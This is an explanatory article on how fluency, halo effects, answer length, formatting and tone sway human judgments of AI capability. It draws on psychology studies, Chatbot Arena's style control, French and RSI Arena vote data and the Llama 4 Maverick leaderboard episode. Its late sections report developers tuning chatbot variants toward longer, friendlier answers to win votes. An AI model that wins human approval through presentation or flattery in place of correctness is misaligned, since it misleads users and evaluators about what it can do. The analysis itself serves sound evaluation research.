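# Surface cues and familiarity as confounds in human judgments of AI capability

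## How an impression of ability forms and why it can mislead

People can judge what an AI system is able to do by setting it tasks with known answers and counting how many it gets right, or by reading its answers or talking to it and forming an opinion. Everyday users mostly do the second, and so do some organised evaluations, such as public websites where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. These opinions depend on whether the answers are correct, but also on how long they are, how neat they look, how confident they sound, how quickly they arrive and how well the person already knows the system. Any of these other factors can raise or lower someone's opinion of a system even when its tested performance stays the same. Psychologists have studied the same problem in judgments of people for about a century, and many of their findings also apply to judgments of AI.

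### Four terms and a pair of answers

Suppose someone asks two systems what fraction of a drug remains in the blood after 18 hours if its half-life is 6 hours. Both explain, in the same words, that 18 hours is three half-lives and each half-life halves the amount, so one eighth remains. The first system writes this as a plain paragraph, while the second adds a heading, numbers the steps and puts the result in bold. A grader who checks the answers against the correct result gives both full marks, but a reader who only skims them may well prefer the second.

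*Capability* is what a system can do across a defined set of tasks, which evaluators estimate from its scores on those tasks. One half-life question gives almost no basis for an estimate, but several hundred pharmacology questions would. An *impression* is a judgment of ability that a person forms by reading, watching or conversing, without scored tasks. The heading, the numbering and the bold type are *surface cues*, features of an answer's presentation that can change while its correctness stays the same. The second answer would have looked just as tidy if both systems had wrongly answered "one sixth".

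A *confound* is something other than ability that both differs between the systems and affects the verdict, so that the verdict can't be credited to ability. A surface cue such as headings is a confound only if it meets both conditions. If both systems use headings, readers' preference for them cancels out, and if only one does but readers don't care, the headings don't affect the verdict. But if one system habitually formats its answers and readers like formatting, a hundred votes for that system could come from better answers, nicer headings or some mixture, and there is no way to tell which from the votes alone.

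Presentation is sometimes part of the task, though. If the task is to explain half-lives to a twelve-year-old, a rater is right to mark down a correct answer that is too muddled for a twelve-year-old to follow. If the question is whether a proof is valid, the same muddle should not count, because a proof can be valid or flawed however well it is written. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that a good editor rewrites the answer without changing its content. The rater's verdict should then change for the explanation but not for the proof. Clear writing does make a proof easier to check, so it may legitimately make the rater more certain that the proof is valid or that it is invalid, but it is not a reason to lean towards "valid".

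### Processing fluency

Presentation influences people's judgments partly through how easy something feels to take in, which psychologists call *processing fluency*. People tend to take this ease as a sign of truth or quality. Its sources can be quite trivial. *Metacognitive experiences as information*, a review by Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), lists the contrast between text and background, legible handwriting, print fonts, clear audio and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

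*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true. The statements, some of them false, named both well-known and obscure cities. They appeared on a white screen, some in highly visible blue or red and others in less visible green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the less visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true more often than chance. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the difference must come from how easy the statements were to read.

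The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13). Repetition has a much larger effect on perceived truth, which a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put at d = 0.49. Many experiments have confirmed the effect of repetition, whereas *Processing of veracity cues* describes the research on purely perceptual ease as thin. Most of that research also finds that ease makes statements seem truer. Hansen and colleagues (2008) again found this for statements in higher contrast, and *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* cites similar results for speech that is easy to understand. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but the modest size of the effect for legibility alone is estimated from few studies.

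People tend to treat the ease of processing a statement as evidence that it is true. The usual explanation, which *The effects of repetition frequency* also gives, is that they learn to do so. Over a lifetime, people encounter true statements more often than any particular false one, so true statements become familiar and easy to process. When people cannot recall a fact, they rely on that feeling of ease. On this account, the habit is reasonable wherever ease and truth are associated. It can also be retrained. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood instead, and found that the usual association was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast.

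### The halo effect

Ease affects how people judge a single statement, while the *halo effect* affects how they judge a whole person or system. One good trait, or a general liking, raises the ratings of other traits. Edward Thorndike first described the effect after asking commanding officers in the US military to rate their subordinates on physical appearance, leadership, loyalty and intelligence. According to *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, the men rated highly on appearance were also rated highly on the other traits.

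Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that a correlation like Thorndike's does not show that one rating influenced another, because good traits may really go together. Likewise, if stronger AI systems also write better, even unbiased raters will give high marks to the ones that write well. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change one trait and hold the others fixed. Nisbett and Wilson did this by staging two interviews of about seven minutes with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he came across as warm and respectful of his students, in the other as cold and distrustful. Each of 118 University of Michigan students saw one version and then rated him.

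The warm version scored 5.48 for liking on an eight-point scale, and the cold version scored 3.18. Students also differed in how they rated traits that had not changed. Most who saw the warm version called his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version called it irritating. His mannerisms showed the same pattern. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but very few of the cold group did. To check whether he had simply smiled more when playing warm, the experimenters showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between versions.

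The students were unaware of this effect. Most of those asked denied that liking him had affected their other ratings, and students in the cold group reported the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking raters of AI answers whether the formatting swayed them is therefore unlikely to reveal whether it did.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people infer qualities they cannot see from those they can, from a strong one, in which their general impression changes how they perceive even what they can see. They cite an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) that is similar to grading a chatbot. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. Those students could read the whole essay, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject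 has much less to go on, so even the weak effect could influence much of their judgment.

Exact replications of the Michigan experiment are hard to find, and the later evidence comes mainly from similar experiments. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who believed that a lecturer was a warm person rated him a more effective teacher than students who believed he was cold, while his supposed academic field made no difference. In *A classic revisited*, students evaluated an instructor after reading an invented "warm" or "cold" description, again after a 30-minute lecture, and again at the end of the semester. The description strongly affected the first evaluation, mainly the ratings of social qualities. In one instructor's larger courses, the cold description raised the academic ratings. But most of the differences had disappeared after the lecture.

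In *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), 2,748 people rated photographs of 462 faces, each in its original form and after a beauty filter, with no rater seeing the same face in both. The same people looked more intelligent with the filter on. In the preprint, attractiveness accounted for 33% of the variance in rated intelligence among the original faces, but only 4% among the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues also cite earlier studies with make-up that found no significant difference. The halo effect of attractiveness is real, but there is no single estimate of its size that could be applied to AI systems, and good direct evidence can reduce it.

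### ELIZA

The best-known early case of people crediting a computer with an ability it lacked is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how it worked. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right for words in a small dictionary of keywords, some of which outrank others. It selects a keyword and tries a list of templates for it until one fits. The template divides the sentence into parts, and the program inserts one of them into a stock reply. For example, if the user types "It seems that you hate me", a template that looks for "you", then anything, then "me" isolates the word "hate", and the program replies "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb would be handled the same way. If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a remark without content or reuses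 material from earlier in the conversation.

The serious ELIZA scripts in 1966 all imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role because it lets one party appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient also assumes that the psychiatrist has background knowledge, insight and the ability to reason. Weizenbaum observed that the speaker supplies all of these assumptions.

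Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper on ELIZA with the thought that once such a program is explained plainly, its magic "crumbles away", but he later wrote that many people who had every opportunity to know how ELIZA worked still credited it with understanding. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) quotes his example of a secretary who had watched him work on the program for months before she began conversing with it. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common the reaction was, but they do show that knowing how a program works doesn't reliably protect against it.

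These reactions surprised Weizenbaum a good deal, although such illusions had interested him for years. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret each other in conversation, and never set out to build a chatbot. Four years before the ELIZA paper, he had published a two-page article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a simple board-game strategy that gave a convincing illusion of spontaneity. ELIZA gave a strong impression of capability while having almost none. A dozen factual questions about boats would have revealed this, but its role as a therapist discouraged people from asking them.

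### The lens model

In the cases of fluency, halo and ELIZA, people use visible cues to judge something they cannot see. How badly this goes depends on how well the cues track the truth and how the judge uses them. The *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these two factors.

The model starts from a set of cases, say 200 AI answers, and a list of measured cues for each, say length, number of headings and number of technical terms. An analyst then fits two regressions on the same cues, as *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out. One predicts the truth (how correct each answer is) and the other predicts the judge's rating. Each regression splits its target into a part that follows from the cues and a leftover part. The leftovers have no linear relation to the cues, so the correlation between truth and rating breaks into two pieces, one for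 the predicted parts and one for the leftovers:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, define the terms as follows:

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy (their word is "achievement"), the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how predictable the truth is from the cues, the multiple correlation of the cues with the truth. At zero, the cues are useless to anybody who combines them linearly.
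- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, the multiple correlation of the cues with the judgments. It is high when one fixed weighting of the cues reproduces nearly all of the judge's ratings.
- $G$ is the match between the two weightings, the correlation between the truth as predicted from the cues and the judgment as predicted from the cues. It is high when the judge leans on the cues that deserve it.
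- $C$ is the correlation between the two leftovers. It picks up whatever valid knowledge the judge has beyond a linear use of the listed cues.

The square roots give the sizes of the leftover parts, which shrink as the cues explain more.

In an invented example, a rater has $G = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.9$ and $C = 0$, and the cues are moderately informative, with $R_e = 0.5$. The rater's accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the same rater judges a batch of answers in which the cues barely track correctness, so that $R_e$ falls to 0.1 while the other values stay the same, accuracy drops to 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054. The rater still uses the cues in the same way and just as consistently, and presumably feels no less sure.

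A second rater would not help. The equation also applies to two judges, with the second judge's ratings in place of the truth. If both weight the cues in the same way, each with a consistency of 0.9, and the parts of their ratings that the cues don't explain are unrelated, their ratings correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That calculation doesn't include $R_e$, so they agree at 0.81 whether their accuracy is 0.27 or 0.054. Averaging more raters of the same kind removes individual noise, which pushes $R_s$ towards 1, but accuracy still can't exceed $G \times R_e$, which is 0.06 in the second batch. High agreement means that the raters share a way of judging, but an outside check, such as a set of verified answers, is needed to find out whether their judgments are accurate.

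Accuracy would improve if the rater worked through the content. Correctness that the rater detects this way is not one of the listed surface cues, so it enters the equation through $C$. With $C = 0.5$ and the uninformative cues of the second batch, the second half of the equation adds about 0.217, and accuracy returns to 0.27.

This also happens in real judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues pooled 31 lens model studies with 49 judgment tasks, from cancer prognosis to weather forecasting. On average, accuracy was 0.39, with $G$ at 0.63, $R_s$ at 0.77 and $R_e$ at 0.73. In the four tasks with psychological experts, polygraph interpreters judged whether people were lying, and psychologists, psychiatrists and others predicted violence among inmates or patients. These experts were consistent ($R_s$ = 0.85) and their cues were informative ($R_e$ = 0.80), yet accuracy was only 0.10 because they consistently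 gave weight to the wrong cues ($G$ = 0.17). A consistent judge can therefore fail by using cues that carry little information or by choosing poorly among cues that carry a lot, and neither problem can be detected from the judge's consistency.

In *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?* (Dong and Xie, 2023), two observers watched the short videos of 177 TikTok users and rated each user on five personality traits. The observers agreed moderately on all five (intraclass correlations from 0.32 to 0.40). But when compared with the users' own questionnaire answers, their combined ratings were significantly accurate only for extraversion, where the correlation was just 0.16. The questionnaire was short and not very reliable, which would lower every accuracy figure somewhat, and there were only two observers. Still, they agreed most closely on openness, where their accuracy was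 about zero.

### Fluent writing in people and in language models

The drop from 0.27 to 0.054 is invented, but there is reason to expect something like it when readers move from human writing to the output of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A person who can write three smooth paragraphs on tax law, with the terms in the right places, has usually spent time on the subject, while someone who hasn't will hesitate, misuse a word or stay vague. Fluent prose is therefore a fairly useful cue to a person's knowledge, and readers have had their whole lives to learn this.

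A language model learns the vocabulary and manner of expert writing from its training text, and it can use them whether or not its answer is right. If its wrong answers read about as smoothly as its right ones, smoothness barely correlates with correctness and cannot help readers tell the two apart. In the equation, this means $R_e$ has fallen while the reader's weights are still those learned from human writing.

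This argument is inferred from how such systems learn, not measured, and it probably holds better for some comparisons than for others. A very weak model does write worse than a strong one, so fluency should still help distinguish them. It should help much less in distinguishing two close competitors, or one system's right answers from its wrong ones. Readers may also adjust with experience, as participants in the study by Silva and colleagues did when ease became associated with falsehood. But those participants were trained to make the new association, while most chatbot users never find out which answers were wrong.

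## Length, formatting and tone in votes between chatbots

Much of the evidence on how length and formatting affect people's judgments of AI comes from Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Developers and journalists often cite its leaderboard as a measure of how good the systems are.

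### How Arena collects votes

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and two systems answer side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting first if the choice isn't clear. The site shows the systems' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison rather than a score because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one scoring scheme. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 systems.

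Hiding the names (*blinding*) keeps a company's reputation mostly out of the vote, and the researchers also discard conversations in which a system or company name appears. But blinding doesn't remove length, headings and tone, which are part of the answers. Voters don't have to know the right answer or look it up, so most Arena votes are impressions they form by reading two answers to their own question.

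### The Bradley-Terry model

A plain win rate would make a poor ranking, since a system that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per system. It gives each system a positive strength $\pi$ and assumes that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

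The odds of a win for A are then $\pi_A/\pi_B$. If $b$ is the natural logarithm of $\pi$, the logarithm of the odds is simply $b_A - b_B$, and the equation becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_A-b_B)}} = \text{sigmoid}(b_A - b_B)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. An analyst finds the scores by running a logistic regression on all the votes, which gives the values of $b$ that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities, so the analyst can set the average score to any value. Leaderboards usually multiply $b$ by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, and add a constant such as 1,000. On that scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

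For example, if A beats B in 60% of votes, the odds are 1.5, the difference in $b$ is 0.405 and A leads by about 70 points. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the two leads add up to 141 points, and the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if no vote has compared them directly.

The equation does not account for why a system wins, so a vote won by a correct answer counts the same as one won by nicer headings.

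### Style control

In August 2024 the Arena team tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* opens by asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The team's method, *style control*, adds measured differences in presentation to the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(b_A - b_B + g \cdot z)$$

Here the four numbers in $z$ measure how much A's answer exceeds B's in length, headers, list items and bold passages. The list $g$ holds one coefficient for each, and $g \cdot z$ is the sum of the four products. The regression estimates $g$ and all the $b$ scores together, and the new $b$ scores compare the systems as if their answers had equal length and formatting.

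Each system has its own score $b$, which would absorb a constant habit of writing long answers. The regression can therefore estimate $g$ only because answers vary from one battle to the next. In effect, it tests whether a system wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. It then applies that estimate to the habitual differences between systems as well.

The scaling of $z$ determines what the coefficients mean. LMSYS divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, measured in tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models process). Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then standardises this relative difference, so one unit is one standard deviation across all battles.

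The coefficient for length was 0.249. If systems A and B are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer in relative terms, A's chance of winning is sigmoid(0.249), or about 56%. On the leaderboard's scale, that advantage equals 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points. It doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra words, because the standard deviation depends on the answers in the pool. If the standard deviation were one third, A's answer would be twice as long as B's.

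The coefficients for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold, or three to five points each. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients for lists and bold rose to 0.111 and 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so part of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for length, or the reverse.

The adjustment changed the overall ranking a good deal below the very top:

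| System | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

With length and formatting controlled for, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first on a subset of hard prompts, while GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4 to 11. LMSYS describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank stayed at 6 and it gained only one place on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus rose higher with the control for formatting alone (to 8) than with the control for length alone (to 14), which suggests that its plain formatting had lowered its rank more than its brevity had. A system's rank on Arena depends on how many others are clearly ahead of it, so a modest change in score can move it several places when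 many systems have similar scores.

After the adjustment for style, two small models fell below larger ones. Many readers will find the new order more believable because they already expected small models to rank lower, so its believability is weak support for the method. Arena nonetheless made the style-controlled ranking its default view in May 2025.

### Tone and emoji

By then, newer systems had also become more cheerful. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated the tone of the chatbots' side of each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more sober Claude 3.7 rose.

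The coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones, while length remained at 0.238. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.004). The gaps are much larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but those rates don't account for which system wrote the answer. If the strongest systems of early 2025 were also the most cheerful, cheerful answers would have won more often even if voters didn't care about tone.

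Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones in 65% of battles and neutral ones in 54%. LMArena's examples of the categories suggest a possible reason. In the "very negative" example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot bluntly but correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The "negative" example is a riddle about a girl with three brothers who each have two sisters. The chatbot complains about the wording and concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. These are only two examples, but they show how a tone label can pick up differences in content, in which case adjusting for tone partly adjusts for correctness.

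### Newer estimates from compar:IA and RSI Arena

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 estimate how style affects other people's votes. In the larger one, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. The votes came from compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. Because some conversations continued after the vote, they reconstructed the exact text on screen when each person voted.

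When the regression included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning (95% interval 16.0 to 22.4). Headers were associated with 9.1% higher odds, lists with 6.6% and emoji with 3.5%, while code blocks made no detectable difference. The researchers then added length and several measures of language, which left 127,092 votes with complete data. The estimate for bold fell to 11.0% (8.8 to 13.6), the estimate for length was 8.3% (5.7 to 10.6), and lists no longer had a significant effect.

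One of the largest estimates was for variety of vocabulary, which Arena's style control doesn't include. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. One standard deviation more variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning (14.9 to 18.9), and the measure is almost unrelated to an answer's length. Greater variety could reflect richer writing, but also more specific content, since technical terms raise it too.

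These percentages are hard to compare with Arena's coefficient of 0.249, which corresponds to 28% higher odds, because Arena standardises the relative difference in length, while Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference. In their study, an extra 100 tokens therefore counts the same whether the answers are short or long.

RSI Arena allows a closer comparison because it copied Arena's method. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model. People then voted between the results at a conference and online, in one round after the first training stage and another after the agents had used the first votes to improve their models. The style estimates rest on 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, so their 95% intervals are wide:

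| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Both rounds are compatible with Arena's 2024 value for length but not for lists, where both intervals lie well above Arena's 0.031. Bold text mattered in the first round but not the second. In France, it was the strongest formatting feature.

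Such disagreements are likely when features usually appear together, because chance variation in the data determines which of them gets the larger coefficient. The sum of the coefficients is steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features has a combined advantage of 0.68 in RSI Arena's first round and 0.73 in its second, enough to win about two thirds of otherwise even matches. Arena's coefficients add up to 0.32, enough to win 58% of such matches. Some of that gap may come from the scaling, since each study uses the spread of its own answers. RSI Arena's first round included a model whose median answer was only 61 tokens, so a standard deviation of relative length could well be a bigger difference there than on Arena.

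In all three studies, longer and more heavily formatted answers won more often. In RSI Arena's first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes with a clear winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. It is much less certain how much of the advantage comes from length, from lists or from bold text.

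The French data also suggest that formatting influences voters less when they have seen more of the conversation. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. People may rely less on looks once they have better evidence, as students in the lecture experiments relied less on an instructor's description after hearing the lecture. But people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully anyway.

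### What style control misses and what it removes

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has measured. Arena's original features did not include variety of vocabulary or tone. Warmth, humour, flattery or a well-chosen example could win votes without making an answer more correct, and any effect they have remains in the system's score.

The adjustment also assumes that a given relative difference in length has the same association with winning whether the answers are short or long. In the French data, extra length, measured as a raw difference, went with 44.6% higher odds of winning in battles between shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds in battles between longer ones. Arena's relative scale should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

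RSI Arena may contain an example of answer length affecting votes even after style control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the ten agents, trained a model that was 207 points behind NVIDIA's own version of the same base model in the first round, after style control. In the second round it was 35 points behind, and its median answer had grown from 61 to 508 tokens. If the control had fully removed the effect of length, longer answers by themselves would not have helped. Perhaps one coefficient corrects too little for very short answers, or the 61-token answers left out things that people wanted to know. The model had also had three more days of training. Length doesn't explain everything in this experiment, since another model gained 98 points without changing the length of its answers.

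The second possibility leads to a more basic problem, because the adjustment can remove credit for real merit. Suppose people ask about the side effects of a medicine, and one answer gives three while the other gives eight, all of them correct and relevant. Voters prefer the second for its content, but it is also longer, so their votes raise the coefficient for length. Style control then lowers the score of every system that tends to write long answers, including systems whose answers are long because they are thorough. LMSYS raises the same problem for reasoning questions, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and may also be more likely to be right.

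The votes alone can't show how much of the effect is bias and how much is merit. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the systems people preferred also tended to use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which fits both explanations. They also found that a system's change in rating after the adjustment correlated at −0.98 with how much formatting it used. This confirms that the arithmetic works as intended, but doesn't show whether systems had deserved the points they lost.

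If style only distorts the votes, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to the results of tests with known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, for the 38 systems that appear in both. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.717, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.703, and the ranking adjusted for formatting, length and language at 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with each of six narrower tests. None of these differences was statistically clear, so they don't show that adjusting for formatting does harm. In RSI Arena, the correlation between test results and votes was 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after.

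These comparisons cover few systems and omit some of the most interesting ones. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on style control on compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th, but the index had no matching score for either. There is good evidence that style control changes the ranking, but none yet that it makes the ranking a better measure of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side and treating the difference between a system's two positions as a sign of how much its place depends on presentation.

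A stronger test would randomly show people the same content with or without formatting. LMSYS announced in 2024 that it planned trials of this kind. Scoring the answers against verified solutions would also show directly whether longer ones are more often correct.

### Preference as a target, and agreement with experts

All of this assumes that votes should measure capability, and one can reasonably object to that. Chiang and colleagues built Arena because fixed tests poorly capture what people do with chatbots. Many requests, such as for a poem or advice about a difficult colleague, have no single correct answer, and test questions can leak into training data. If the aim is to learn which answers people like, votes measure that directly, and it would be odd to correct the results for people's preference for headings.

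Formatting can also be useful in itself. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schneider and others (2018) of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals on average helped people remember and apply what they were learning. An answer is better if bold type helps the reader find an important warning. As with the half-life explanation and the proof, a preference for formatting becomes a confound only when somebody uses the vote as evidence of something else, such as which system knows more law or makes fewer mistakes.

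For that use, it matters whether voters notice mistakes. Chiang and colleagues tested this with 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them and checked the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. Arena's voters agreed with an individual expert in 73% to 83% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama-2-13B and 79% of those against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

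Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but these figures sound more impressive than they are. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its battles against Llama-2-13B according to the voters, and 89% according to the first expert. Two people who favour one side that strongly will often agree by chance. If their verdicts on individual battles had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), and the actual agreement with this expert was 72.8%. The other three comparisons between voters and experts did better than chance, by about 5, 7 and 12 percentage points. (The calculation treats every battle as a win or a loss, and ties would change it somewhat.)

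The test therefore shows that voters recognise a much stronger system over many battles. It gives weaker evidence that they can tell which of two particular answers is better, and no evidence that they can rank close competitors, which decide the top of a leaderboard. The experts also gave GPT-4-Turbo more wins against both opponents than the voters did. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

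### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed that a developer could submit one version of a model to Arena and release another. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the model on 5 April. In the launch message, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the released version noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena.

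Arena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the battles. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected of developers, and that it would update its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* paraphrases Meta as replying that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The article also points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But readers had no notice that its results didn't apply to the model they could download.

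Arena then added the released version to the leaderboard. It placed 32nd, according to an X post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The fall from second to 32nd may not be due to style alone, because the two versions were different models and Meta may have changed more than the style. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in the published battles, the experimental version wrote longer and more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Of these features, length is the most likely to have won votes, since emoji had a coefficient of about zero in Arena's own regression. The experimental version also lost places when Arena controlled for style and tone, which fits the idea that presentation helped it, though neither Arena nor Meta said in their statements by how much.

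### Tuning a system to the voters

Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried out. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 launch. They argue that testing many variants in private and publishing only the best score inflates that score. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

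A variant's measured score depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited, so picking the highest of many scores tends to favor a variant that was lucky. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from this and reported about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. They also submitted the same Cohere model to Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

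LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants to differ, and that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. By LMArena's own analysis, the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then shrinks towards zero as new votes on the published model reduce the weight of lucky early ones. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

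This is a good reply to the concern about luck, and the simulation is weak evidence for any particular number of points. But private testing also lets a developer find the variant that voters actually prefer, and new votes don't correct for that. If one of 27 variants wins because its answers are longer and friendlier, the next 3,000 voters will probably like it for the same reasons. LMArena maintains that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That follows if a better model means one that people prefer. But if a variant was chosen for its manner, its score would mislead anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of capability, and more votes would make the score more precise without correcting the error.

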